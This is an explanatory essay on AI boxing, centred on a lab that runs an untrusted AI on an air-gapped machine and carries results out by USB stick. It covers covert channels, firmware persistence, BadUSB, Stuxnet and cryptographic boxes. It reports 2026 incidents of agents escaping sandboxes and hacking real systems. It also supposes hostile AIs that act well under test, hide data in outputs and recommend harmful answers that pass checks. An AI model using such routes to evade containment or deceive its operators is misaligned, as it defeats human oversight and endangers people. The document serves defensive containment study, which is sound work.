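# Whether an air-gapped AI can be kept from harming its operators

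## The proposal: a sealed computer, a USB stick and a result

AI containment, also known as boxing, means isolating an artificial intelligence to limit what it can affect, whatever its aims. The strictest common form uses an air gap, meaning that the computer has no network connection to other machines, whether by cable, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Armed forces and power companies have used air gaps for decades to keep attackers out of sensitive systems. In AI containment, the possible attacker is already inside, and the gap is meant to stop it from reaching anything else.

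A small organisation could afford to try one version of the idea. Its staff run a powerful, untrusted AI on a computer with no network connection, carry data in and results out on a USB stick, and then destroy the stick. It is harder than it looks to tell whether this would keep them safe, mainly because somebody will use the results.

### The procedure

Suppose a laboratory has test data on 1,000 chemical compounds and enough money to make 20 of them. The chemists think an AI would choose better than they would. The operators, meaning the people who load the data, read the results and act on them, go through these steps:

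1. They take a computer with no network hardware, put it in a locked room and install the AI on it.
2. They copy the data on the 1,000 compounds to a USB stick, add the question "which 20 should we make?", and plug the stick into the sealed machine.
3. They let the AI run, for an hour or for a week.
4. The AI writes its answer, a list of 20 names, to the stick, and an operator carries the stick out of the room.
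5. The operators plug the stick into an ordinary computer and read the list.
6. They destroy the stick.
7. They make the 20 compounds.

The operators read the stick before they destroy it, so destroying it cannot undo any effects of reading it. The laboratory gets no benefit until step 7, so operators who stopped after step 3 would avoid all risk from the answer but would have wasted the money they spent running the computer.

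In computer security terms, the stick carried out in step 4 is the output channel, the route by which the operators intend results to leave the machine. A covert channel is a route for information that nobody designed as one, such as the faint radio signals that a working processor gives off. The capacity of either kind of channel is the largest number of bits it can carry per use, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A 64-gigabyte stick holds about 500 billion bits, and a list of 20 names needs only a tiny fraction of them.

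An oracle is an AI that is only permitted to answer questions. The laboratory's machine is an oracle in practice, since all it can officially do is fill in a list. Operators who plan to ask it a second question may add a secure reset, which returns the machine to a known clean state so that nothing carries over from one run to the next.

### Three questions that people run together

"Is the box safe?" can mean at least three things.

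The question can mean whether the AI can get out, for example if a copy of it runs on another computer or it gains control of one. The air gap is meant to prevent this. Security engineers are best equipped to answer this version of the question.

The question can also mean whether the AI can harm people without getting out. The operators read whatever is on the stick. If the file holds a threat, or a cleverly misleading message to the chemist on duty, it may do damage as soon as someone reads it, even with every copy of the AI still in the locked room.

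The question can also mean whether the AI can harm people through what they do with its answer. For example, the fourteenth name on the list might belong to a compound that passes all of the laboratory's routine checks but breaks down into something poisonous after some months in a warm storeroom. The AI would never have left the machine, and nobody would have read anything alarming, because the file contained only 20 names. The operators would have burned the stick long before, but they would have made the poison themselves.

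Answering "no" to one of these questions does not settle the other two. Much of the disagreement about boxing comes from people answering different questions. An engineer who calls an air gap close to unbreakable and a philosopher who calls it useless may both be right, if the engineer is thinking about escape and the philosopher about the fourteenth compound.

### Why assume the AI might be hostile

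Anyone testing the procedure should assume that the AI is capable and may be misaligned, meaning that it may pursue aims its operators did not intend. They don't have to believe that the AI is malicious, just as a bank that builds a vault doesn't have to believe that its clerks are thieves.

The possibility is worth taking seriously because of how developers make these systems. They train an AI by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its aims, and more than one aim can produce the same good scores. An AI that developers reward whenever chemists approve of its lists could end up aiming at good compounds or at the chemists' approval. As long as the chemists can tell good compounds from bad ones, both aims lead to identical lists, so this kind of testing can't distinguish them. The lists start to differ when the chemists can no longer check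 them, which is also when the AI is most useful. Worse, a sufficiently capable AI with aims of its own would have a reason to behave well whenever it might be under test. A good record is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software.

### From mailing lists to laboratories

The idea predates the AI systems it is now applied to. Around the turn of the century, subscribers to futurist mailing lists argued over whether a few programmers could lock a superhuman AI in a computer and talk to it safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the sceptics, responded with role-playing games in which he played the AI and tried to talk his way out. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom at Oxford published a long academic analysis of oracles, isolated AIs that are also restricted to answering questions. Armstrong later asked whether an oracle could be designed with no motive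 to influence its readers.

In 2025 the computer scientists James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed Guillotine, a design for a hypervisor, the layer of software that sits beneath an operating system and controls what it can reach. They assume that an advanced AI could go rogue, as the Oxford group did. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), the Harvard research centre that Mickens directs, described Guillotine as an air-gapped, hardware-enforced chamber with fail-safes, modelled on the containment structures at nuclear power plants.

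### The summer of 2026

Until recently, all this was preparation for machines that did not exist. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its sandbox, a walled-off environment for running untrusted programs. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that the agent got out by finding a zero-day in the sandbox, which is a flaw that the software's makers did not know about. Landymore's *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control* (2026) puts the number of escaped agents at 1,000. The agents took over online message boards to communicate and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

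Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked real systems during routine security testing. They took other people's login details, planted malware in genuine code repositories and searched the internet for poorly secured machines. Axios reported that Anthropic traced the problem to a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator, which had left the models with internet access. Meta and Google have since reported similar incidents.

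Neither the OpenAI case nor the Anthropic one was a failure of an air gap. Anthropic's models had a working connection that somebody thought was absent. OpenAI's agents broke through a software wall, and there must have been a physical route to the internet on the other side. Without network hardware, both attacks would have failed, at least by the route they took, so the incidents are fairly good evidence for the sealed computer as a way to prevent escape. They provide almost no evidence about the fourteenth compound, because the damage was done over a network and didn't depend on anyone following advice.

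### The October letter

On 13 October 2026 a group of scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which has 420 signatures. The signatories come from 34 countries, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), and include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on deep learning underlies today's language models. In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026), David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said that the drafters had first talked with people in both the AI and security communities.

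They write that the summer's incidents can be seen either as a sign that AI alignment matters or as an irresponsible lapse in standard security practice. They don't choose between these views, and ask for both better alignment and stronger sandboxes. They argue that the need is urgent because developers have only a limited ability to predict whether a model's actions will cause a security failure, whether through misaligned goals or something else. They also argue that future incidents will do far more damage to critical infrastructure unless practices change at once.

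They make three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models, meaning models able to carry out cyberattacks, should adopt high-assurance containment immediately and "initially default to airgapping".
- An international body should standardise practices for alignment and for forms of containment that, unlike an air gap, permit things like internet access. It should also keep a record of containment failures.
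- Organisations must report such failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* calls for an air gap "initially" and "in the short term", with no end date and no test for a model to pass. The second recommendation suggests that the signatories expect developers to reconnect models once there are agreed standards for running them safely online. Landymore told readers that the scientists wanted models cut off "until they're proven safe", but the letter does not include that condition, and a temporary air gap is a much more modest request.

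The letter also covers less than the laboratory's procedure. It describes airgapping as "disconnecting from the internet". A machine that could still reach every other computer in the building would arguably fit that description, though it would have no air gap in the sense used here. The signatories do not discuss USB sticks, or who reads a model's output and what the reader then does. These omissions matter little in a letter about models that attack other people's computers, but they mean the letter can be cited as an authority on escape and not much else.

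### The critics

The best-known dissenter is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and who did not sign the letter. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an interview LeCun gave to *Fortune* some days before the letter appeared. He had "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

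This is a weak objection to air gaps. If the trouble was leaky sandboxes, the obvious remedy is a container with fewer leaks, and the signatories had conceded the lapse in security practice in their opening paragraph. The security specialists in Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, argued in September that developers can test language models and largely control them with established security and policy measures. That is also a weak objection, because disconnecting a dangerous machine is among the most established of those measures. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters a few days before the letter that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Her position counts against a new international body but has no bearing on air gaps.

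The main disagreement is over the assumption of misalignment. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun said. Yet he also said that they "were supposed to be in sandboxes", so the people running the tests did not intend them to reach other companies' systems. Both statements can be true. If an agent is told to solve a hacking exercise and breaks out to do better, it is following its orders in a sense. It is also pursuing something its operators did not intend, so it counts as misaligned on the definition above. The incidents show test agents taking the nearest shortcut, but they do not establish the more worrying possibility of an AI that hides its aims and works patiently against the people who run it.

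This dispute hardly matters for the air gap itself, because the lack of a network connection stops an over-literal AI and a scheming one equally well. It matters more once the USB stick leaves the room. An over-literal AI might return the 20 compounds that score best on the laboratory's tests, including a few that do well only because the tests are poor. A hostile one might return 20 that it had picked to do damage, and either list would look plausible to the operators.

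## What an air gap closes and what it leaves open

The laboratory's problem is older than AI. In the early 1970s many users shared one large computer, and some wanted to run programs that belonged to strangers. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a user could let such a program work on private data and be sure it would not pass the data on. Engineers still use the terms he introduced, and with them we can describe fairly exactly which routes out of the sealed machine an air gap blocks.

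### Lampson's confinement problem

Suppose a firm runs its payroll through a tax program that a stranger wrote. The firm gets its tax figures back, and the stranger gets a copy of the firm's bill. The stranger could have written the program to hide somebody's salary in the bill's last digits. Lampson thought that a strict format for bills could cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that stopping it altogether would take much more drastic measures.

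Lampson listed other leaks too, some of them obvious, such as a service that saves the payroll in a file its owner can open later. The subtlest one arises because programs on a shared computer slow each other down, so a service can signal to another program by varying the load it puts on the machine. The signal may be very slow, but he pointed out that a suitable code will get a message through reliably as long as the effect isn't zero.

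He sorted all these routes into three kinds:

- Storage channels are places where the service can write something and another program can read it, such as files.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill.
- Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the service's effect on the speed of the machine.

The simplest rule that would stop every leak is what Lampson called total isolation, under which a confined program "shall make no calls on any other program". He thought this "quite impractical". On a shared computer, even reading a file meant calling the supervisor, now called the operating system, and another user might notice the effects of the call. He proposed instead to trust the supervisor to block each route for leaks in turn.

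Masking blocks leaks through legitimate and covert channels by letting the customer decide everything that goes into them. For the bill, which is a legitimate channel, the vendor publishes its prices and the customer works out the amount in advance. The service can accept or refuse the job but can't change the amount. For covert channels, the supervisor has to force the service into a pattern the customer has chosen, for instance by slowing it down. A customer who finds this too burdensome can settle for limiting the channel's capacity.

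### The sealed machine in Lampson's terms

The laboratory is the customer and the AI is the service. There is no obvious owner, because the worry is that the AI may have aims of its own. It would then be both the suspect program and the party that gains from a leak.

An air gap amounts to total isolation for a whole computer. Lampson found total isolation impractical because customers, services and owners all had to share one machine. A laboratory that can afford a separate computer for the AI avoids this problem. The AI can call the operating system as often as it likes, because no other user is there to notice. The 2026 breakouts did not test this arrangement. OpenAI's agents, for instance, escaped through the only network route the company allowed them, as the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026).

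Most storage channels don't reach outside the locked room. The AI can write to the computer's disk and perhaps to its firmware, the software built into the hardware components, but no outsider can read either. The exception is the USB stick. Anything the AI writes to it besides the 20 names, including malware, reaches an ordinary computer in step 5. Lampson also required that a confined program be memoryless, so that it could not keep information from one call to the next. An air gap doesn't prevent the AI from keeping information this way, so operators with a second question need a secure reset.

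Covert channels can still carry small amounts of data across an air gap, because computers give off heat and radio signals. *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that researchers in 2015 sent 1 to 8 bits an hour between two air-gapped computers that already had malware on them and stood no more than 40 centimetres apart. Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher in the title, said of air-gapping in September 2026, "I'm not convinced that would be sufficient". But at 8 bits an hour, a file that filled the laboratory's stick would take about seven million years to leak, and the operators can keep other computers out of the room.

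The list of 20 names is the legitimate channel. In his lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov describes Lampson's legitimate channels as "declared outputs", and the list is the only output the operators have declared. Lampson's own example was the bill. He didn't count the tax figures as a leak, because he wanted to stop a service from sending information to anyone "except its caller", and the payroll already belonged to the firm. A perfectly confined service can therefore send its customer any information, and this exempt route matters most for the laboratory.

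Masking can't close it either. The firm can work out its bill in advance, but the chemists need the AI because they can't work out their list in advance. They can fix the format and require 20 names from the 1,000 in the data, but they have to let an AI they don't trust choose the names.

Lampson noticed this danger. He wrote that a service, besides leaking data, "may not perform as advertised", and he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program beforehand. He set the problem aside, partly because the customer could at least use the incorrect output as evidence when claiming compensation, whereas a leak usually leaves no trace. That seems reasonable for a tax program. But the evidence against the fourteenth compound would appear only after some months in a warm storeroom, and compensation would come too late for anyone it had poisoned.

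### Secrecy and sabotage

Security engineers now treat Lampson's two injuries as failures of two properties, confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means that secrets don't reach people who shouldn't have them. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the information and programs people rely on, so that untrusted information can't steer trusted decisions.

The standard early treatment of integrity is MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force. Biba observed that military computer security had until then meant controlling who could read classified information. He wanted equally strict control over who could change it. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Its contents are hardly secret, but the armed forces would use it to plan their movements in a national emergency, so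 a false entry could do far more damage than a leak.

Biba also distinguished direct from indirect sabotage by comparing them with assaults on a person. An attacker with a knife is a direct threat, while poison hidden in food is an indirect one because the victim has to eat it. The fourteenth compound is an indirect threat, much like the poisoned food.

His remedy was to give every person, program and file an integrity level, which records how far others can trust it. He then proposed several policies, of which the strictest has two rules. Write I(x) for the integrity level of x. Then:

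- a program P may read a file A only if I(P) ≤ I(A), so it reads only what is at least as trustworthy as itself;
- a program P may write to a file B only if I(B) ≤ I(P), so it alters only what is no more trustworthy than itself.

The military rules for secrecy are the reverse of Biba's, since they let people read at or below their clearance and write at or above it. Biba's two rules imply that I(B) ≤ I(P) ≤ I(A) whenever information passes from file A through program P to file B. The same holds for each further step, so information can never end up in a file with a higher integrity level than the file it started in, however many programs handle it.

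In the laboratory, an untrusted AI belongs at the lowest level, and so does anything it writes. The decision about which compounds to make belongs much higher, and the strict policy forbids the people who make that decision from reading the AI's list. This would protect them from the list but make the AI useless to them.

Biba described two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a chemist may read the list but then drops to the AI's level. The laboratory would have to treat the chemist's later decisions as though the AI had made them, and keep the resulting compounds away from anything that mattered until somebody had vetted them independently. Biba admitted that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", since readers can lose the right to alter files they need for their own work. Under the ring policy, anyone may read anything and keep their level, but has to check what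 they read. The laboratory's procedure is closest to the ring policy, because the chemists read an untrusted list, keep their authority to act on it and rely on their routine tests to catch anything wrong. This protects the laboratory only against problems those tests can detect, and the fourteenth compound passes them.

Militaries use air gaps to keep classified files confidential by storing them on machines with no outside connection. An air gap is also a good defence against an AI escaping, because an AI consists of one or more files, and a copy can't run elsewhere unless those files get out.

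Some air gaps do protect integrity. A power company may disconnect its control room from the internet so that nobody online can send false commands to a turbine. In that case, the untrusted parties are outside the gap and the decisions that need protecting are inside. In the laboratory, the untrusted party is inside and the decisions are made outside, by staff who carry the untrusted information across themselves. If the list leads them to make a poison, integrity has failed even though the air gap has worked as intended.

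The laboratory also can't protect itself by telling the AI less. *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, notes that a program can't leak a secret it hasn't read, but it can introduce untrustworthy information without reading anything. If the chemists removed sensitive data, the risk of a leak would fall, but the AI could still put a dangerous compound on the list.

### Six requirements for a container

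The best-known technical argument against relying on an air gap alone is in *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. The paper is about developers who want to test such a system before using it, when the test itself may be dangerous.

They illustrate this with an AI trained to get high scores in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code on the console by playing in unusual ways. An AI that found the same bugs could set its own score. To get a still higher score, it might break out of the simulated console and into the server running the test. That would be a security breach even though the AI's only goal was a high score in Mario.

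A container, in their sense, is whatever surrounds the AI to keep such tests safe and the results trustworthy, and they give six requirements for one. The last column of the table shows how each applies to a computer whose only protection is an air gap.

| Requirement | What it means | Does an air gap meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent unintended input and output channels | The AI sends and receives information only by the routes its developers chose | Partly: it removes the network, but leaves radio signals, deleted files on the disk and notes that survive between runs |
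| Protect logs and debugging information | Developers who inspect the AI see what it actually computed | No |
| Enable reliable checks | Tripwires shut the AI down if it misbehaves, and it can't remove them | No |
| Ensure reproducibility | The same inputs always give the same result | No, though it does remove network traffic as a source of variation |
| Support secure reset | The hardware returns to a clean state after each test | No |
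| Guarantee test isolation | Tests that run together, or on the same hardware, can't signal to each other | Partly: it separates computers, but not two tests on one computer |

By this measure, an air gap meets none of the six in full. Babcock and colleagues conclude that it is "not sufficient to just air-gap a computer", because doing so reduces the number of channels but leaves the test data and the hardware unprotected. A year later, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) repeated the point and added monitoring systems to what an air gap leaves unprotected.

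They also doubted that developers would keep the gap intact. People who run into technical problems may connect something to get round them, and equipment for suppressing radio leaks is mostly in military hands. Disconnection also disrupts work at a company whose engineers are used to working online. After the incidents of 2026, at least one company decided to accept some of that disruption. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported in October that the company's most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training, though this still falls short of an air gap.

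Of the missing requirements, secure reset probably matters most to a laboratory that only wants a list. Suppose the chemists first test the AI on compounds whose properties they already know, and move on to the real data only if it does well. This precaution depends on the AI being unable to distinguish the trial from the real run. A hostile AI that can write to the firmware could behave well in the trial, leave a record that the trial is over, and misbehave when it finds that record in the real run. The chemists can prevent this by buying a second computer for the real run and installing the AI on it from the original copy, not from the used machine.

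The logs also matter if the chemists want to know why the AI chose the fourteenth compound. An air gap alone may not stop the AI from altering the record of its own reasoning, and if the AI can alter that record, the explanation is no more trustworthy than the list.

Babcock and colleagues are mainly concerned with the integrity of the test, and they don't show that an air gap fails because of what operators do with an answer. They hope to supply the missing protections by layering existing tools, so that a flaw in one layer doesn't give the AI control of the whole machine. A laboratory could meet all six requirements, with accurate logs, working tripwires and an uncompromised machine, and still make a poison because it was on the list.

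They do recognise that outputs are a hazard. They write that a container provides the mechanism for restricting what the AI can communicate, and its developers have to decide on the restrictions. They suggest that an untrusted AI beyond some level of intelligence should not hold two-way conversations, and that beyond a higher level even its log files need careful handling. They also mention limiting the AI to a few multiple-choice questions, which they class as "heavy" containment, meaning that it would severely reduce the AI's usefulness or slow its development.

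### Running the AI under encryption

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposed running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data that it can't read. This would isolate the AI far more thoroughly than a locked room.

Ordinary encryption turns a message x into a scrambled version, E(x), that is unreadable without the secret key. With fully homomorphic encryption, anybody can take E(x) and produce E(f(x)), for any computation f, without learning x or f(x). For example, someone who has E(3) and E(4) can produce E(7) without learning that the answer is 7. Not long before Christiano wrote, the cryptographer Craig Gentry had shown that this is possible, assuming computers can't efficiently solve a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

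An AI is a computation, so it can run this way too. For the laboratory the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The operators create a public key, which scrambles data, and a secret key, which unscrambles it. They keep the secret key well away from the machine that will run the AI.
2. They use the public key to encrypt the AI and the data on the 1,000 compounds.
3. The machine runs the encrypted AI on the encrypted data for a fixed time and produces an encrypted list.
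4. Still under encryption, an automatic test checks the list. The operators decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether it passed.
5. If it passed, they decrypt the list. If it failed, they delete it unread.

Christiano imagined a more ambitious use, in which operators would ask a dangerous AI to design another AI that was "certifiably friendly", meaning that a program could verify that it would behave well. The operators would run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only its message. He said the technique would also work for more modest questions.

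The encryption guarantees that the AI, while running, has "no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world". Christiano argues this by contradiction. Suppose the AI could change the machine's heat or radio signals in a way that somebody could detect. That person could then tell an encrypted AI from some harmless encrypted program by observing the machine. But the encryption is designed so that nobody without the secret key can tell two encrypted things apart, so the person would have broken it. If the encryption is secure, then, the AI can't signal through the hardware, and the covert channels that an air gap leaves open are closed.

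The argument depends on the lattice problem being as hard as cryptographers believe, and on the AI having no access to the secret key. Christiano worried that a sufficiently powerful AI with enough sensor data might recover the key from the radiation given off by a computer using it. He suggested doing the steps that use the key on a quantum computer. *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a post from December 2023, describes a more ambitious design that would work only on quantum computers.

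The other obstacle is speed. In 2010 Christiano called the known methods "very inefficient". Cryptographers have improved them a great deal since then, but on ordinary processors an encrypted computation still generally takes thousands of times as long as a plain one, and often longer. Even a 1,000-fold slowdown would turn a one-hour run into six weeks and a one-week run into 19 years. The slowdown is a particular problem for large AI models, which already strain the hardware.

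Readers objected that Christiano was bound to have missed something. He replied that the weak point was the test for friendliness, not the quarantine. One reader thought people were very unlikely to learn how to verify an AI built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one themselves. Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but he conceded that even defining "friendly" formally might be as hard as the original problem.

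The laboratory needs only a good list, not a friendly AI, but it has the same trouble with the test. Christiano's main caveat was that the operators need an automatic way to screen the output that doesn't leave the AI enough room to do harm. If a question has a single correct answer that a program can verify, the AI can only give that answer or fail, but if several answers would pass, the AI influences the operators by choosing among them.

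Many lists of 20 compounds would pass any test the chemists could write. A program can reject a list that has 21 names or includes a known poison, but not a compound that becomes poisonous in a warm storeroom, unless somebody has thought to check for that. The chemists could use the encryption, wait 19 years and decrypt the same 20 names that the air-gapped machine would have written to the stick in a week.

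## What destroying the USB stick achieves

By the time the laboratory's operators burn the USB stick in step 6, the list is also on an ordinary computer, in a chemist's notebook, on the order forms for ingredients and in the memory of everyone who read it. Burning the stick destroys one copy of the list, along with anything else on the stick that nobody noticed.

### What a stick can hold besides a list

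A USB stick contains more memory than its owner can see. Manufacturers include spare cells, and a chip called the controller moves data around so that no cell wears out early. The US government's draft advice on erasing storage devices, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, July 2025), warns that users of flash memory may therefore be unable to overwrite everything it has held. An operator who deletes the AI's files and fills the stick with new ones may leave some of the old data behind.

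The controller also runs its own firmware. In 2014 the German security firm SRLabs described an attack called BadUSB, in which a stick with altered firmware poses as a keyboard and types commands into the computer. Malware scanners can't read the firmware, so the operators could get a clean scan and a file of 20 names from a stick that was also typing commands into their computer. *The Fundamental Insecurity of USB* (Schneier, 2014) points out that malware on a computer can alter the firmware of a stick plugged into it, so a hostile AI might do this in step 4. Some manufacturers now sell sticks that accept only digitally signed firmware, which makes the attack much harder.

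Thorough destruction removes the hidden data and the altered firmware, and ensures that nobody finds the stick in a drawer next year and uses it again. The method matters, though. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft lists burning and melting among the ways to destroy a device, but advises against shredding or pulverising anything except the least sensitive data, because modern devices pack so much into a small space. Cutting a stick in half may leave parts that a specialist can read. The final version appeared that September. According to the announcement of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, it replaces most details of technique with references to outside standards. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

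This advice is meant to stop strangers from recovering data from a discarded device, but in the laboratory the people at risk are those who read the stick on purpose.

Burning the stick also destroys evidence. If the fourteenth compound turned poisonous in the warehouse, investigators would want to know whether the AI had written anything to it besides the list. A laboratory that locked its used sticks in a safe could let them check, but somebody might one day plug one in.

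### Before or after reading

An altered stick can act as soon as someone plugs it in, so destroying it an hour later would not undo any infection it had already caused. SRLabs warned that the resulting malware can infect the controllers of other USB devices on the same computer. Reinstalling the operating system may not help either, SRLabs added, because the stick that holds the installation files may also be infected, as may a built-in webcam.

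When the operators destroy the USB stick matters more than how they destroy it. They could destroy it unread, or follow the procedure and destroy it after reading it on an ordinary computer. They could also read it on a second sealed computer, copy the 20 names onto paper by hand, then burn the stick and wipe that computer.

| Danger | Destroy it unread | Read it on an ordinary computer, then destroy it | Read it on a second sealed computer, then destroy it and wipe the computer |
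|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody later finds or reuses the stick | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Malware reaches the laboratory's other computers | Prevented | Not prevented | Prevented, if only the paper leaves the room |
| A message on the stick misleads or threatens its reader | Prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| The chemists make the fourteenth compound | Prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

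Destroying the stick unread makes the answer harmless but useless, although one design discussed later benefits from erasing answers at random before anyone sees them.

The second sealed computer improves on the original procedure and requires little more than a cheap laptop and ten minutes of copying. Any malware on the stick would reach only a computer with no network connection and nothing worth attacking. Wiping the disk might leave altered firmware behind, so the operators should destroy the laptop as well, or never use it for anything else. The handwritten list contains only what a person saw and chose to write down. This works for 20 names but not for a 10,000-line computer program, which nobody would copy by hand. Copying by hand also doesn't check the choice of compounds, because a careful operator will copy the fourteenth name as accurately as the others.

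### Stuxnet and agent.btz

Removable drives have long carried malware into isolated computers and information back out. The most famous case is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) discovered in 2010. The security specialist Bruce Schneier describes it in *Air Gaps* as American and Israeli malware that attacked Iran's Natanz nuclear plant.

In February 2011, engineers at the security company Symantec published an analysis of the Stuxnet worm. In what they called speculation, they suggested that it first spread through a local network, then used removable drives for the "last and final hop" to computers that staff used to program industrial machinery. Those computers were never on an untrusted network. The worm's makers had built in everything it needed for the sabotage because it couldn't rely on reaching them from there. It also hid its changes from anyone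 who inspected the machinery's code.

Stuxnet also kept records, adding each infected computer's details to the copy it left there, so a copy found elsewhere listed the machines along its route. Using 3,280 samples, Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to 10 initial ones at five organisations. Three of the 10 came from one USB stick plugged into three computers at the same organisation. Burning that stick after its first use would have prevented the second and third infections but not the first. Stuxnet was also designed to delete itself from a stick after the stick had infected three computers.

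The other well-known case, agent.btz, shows how little an attacker needs. Lynn (2010), then US deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that the infection began in 2008 with an infected flash drive in a military laptop in the Middle East. The worm then spread through both classified and unclassified systems. According to Garamone (2010), in *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, somebody had been using the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. The laboratory's operators do much the same in step 2.

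Shachtman (2010) explained in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* that the worm copied itself from drives to computers and back onto other drives. Destroying the original stick would therefore not have ended the outbreak. The clean-up took nearly 14 months, and the Pentagon banned removable drives from November 2008 to February 2010. The general in charge of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the military's network and still had no answer more than a month later.

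It is unclear whether agent.btz got any secrets out. Lynn called the worm a "digital beachhead" from which data could go to foreign servers, but Shachtman noted that the secret networks had only very thin connections to the public internet. People also disagree about who was responsible. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency that he wouldn't name, some of the officers who fought the worm doubted this, and Schneier thought it was probably Chinese while others suspected Russia. They agreed that the worm was unsophisticated. Symantec had rated its family a very low risk in 2007.

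The security company ESET (2021) found that all 17 toolkits then known for attacking air-gapped networks used USB drives to move data in and out. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) described a North Korean campaign that was still using them this way in December 2025.

Each of these attackers had to get someone to carry their software in, while the laboratory's operators already carry the AI's files out as part of their job. But the laboratory has one sealed machine, a few staff and good reason to expect trouble, whereas the Pentagon didn't know how many computers it had.

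### Safer ways to carry a file

Schneier wrote *Air Gaps* in October 2013, after setting up an isolated computer to work on the documents Edward Snowden leaked. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) is a two-page guide for people who run industrial equipment. Both recommend using only storage devices from a trusted source and turning off Autorun, the Windows feature that starts programs on a drive automatically, which Agent.btz relied on.

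Otherwise, NIST mostly assumes that an organisation will keep using its sticks. It advises staff to scan them before and after use, reformat them before using them on different equipment and write-protect them when only reading files from them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) likewise advises scanning imported data for malicious content and quarantining whatever fails. This is sensible against ordinary malware, but scanners are best at recognising known attacks, and a capable AI might write a new one. NIST also suggests checking a file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. In the laboratory, a matching hash would prove only that the list had not changed since the AI wrote it.

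Schneier paid more attention to which files people carry and what they carry them on. He preferred plain text files, because office documents and PDFs can contain small programs. The laboratory can easily use plain text, since a list of names needs no formatting. But a computer has to read the stick's file system before it can open any file. In *A Better Air Gap*, a reply to Schneier, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis counted 7,459 lines of code in Linux for the usual USB file system and 3,915 for the one used on CDs. An attacker who found a mistake in that code could exploit it with a stick whose only visible file was harmless text.

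Schneier also preferred write-once discs to USB sticks. Malware can write to a stick silently, but it can't spin up a disc drive without making a noise that someone would notice. The user can also look at the back of a disc to see roughly how much data is on it, and a disc has no controller of its own to reprogram. In the laboratory the noise would reveal little, because the operators expect the sealed machine to write something in step 4. Looking at the disc is more useful, since 20 names should leave almost all of it blank.

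Schneier's rule of filling a device's spare space with random files would be a mistake here. He suggested this, along with using the smallest possible device, to leave no room for stolen data. A reader objected that random filler is a risk unless someone can verify it, and proposed a fixed pattern instead. The objection is stronger in the laboratory, because the sealed machine would generate the filler and a hostile AI could hide data in it.

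Spinellis proposed doing without storage devices. He would connect the two computers by a simple serial cable, with a small receiving program that limits the names and types of files it accepts. He wanted to protect the isolated computer from the one on the internet, but the laboratory could use the same design to protect the outside computer from the sealed one. The laboratory would number the compounds from 1 to 1,000, and the receiving program would accept 20 numbers and discard everything else. Leaving out the wire that carries data back to the sealed machine would make the link one-way. The operators would have no USB stick to destroy, though the sealed machine would no longer have an air gap in the strict sense. Copying one short list with pencil and paper is simpler.

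### What the AI remembers

The operators will probably want more than one list, perhaps 20 compounds every month. If the AI can keep notes on the sealed machine, it can split a plan into steps that each look harmless. In March it might recommend a compound that is safe unless it touches a certain solvent, and in June it might recommend that solvent. Chemists who checked each list separately would find nothing wrong, and burning both USB sticks would not prevent the harm.

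Destroying the stick wouldn't remove notes the AI had left in the computer's firmware, so the secure reset that Babcock and colleagues require matters just as much. They add that the AI should never have the access it would need to rewrite firmware. Schneier mentioned a partial remedy, a "stateless" operating system that starts from a read-only disc and saves no changes to itself. He warned that it was not foolproof, and it wouldn't remove notes from firmware. Replacing the computer would remove them, and the chemists could do that after a trial run.

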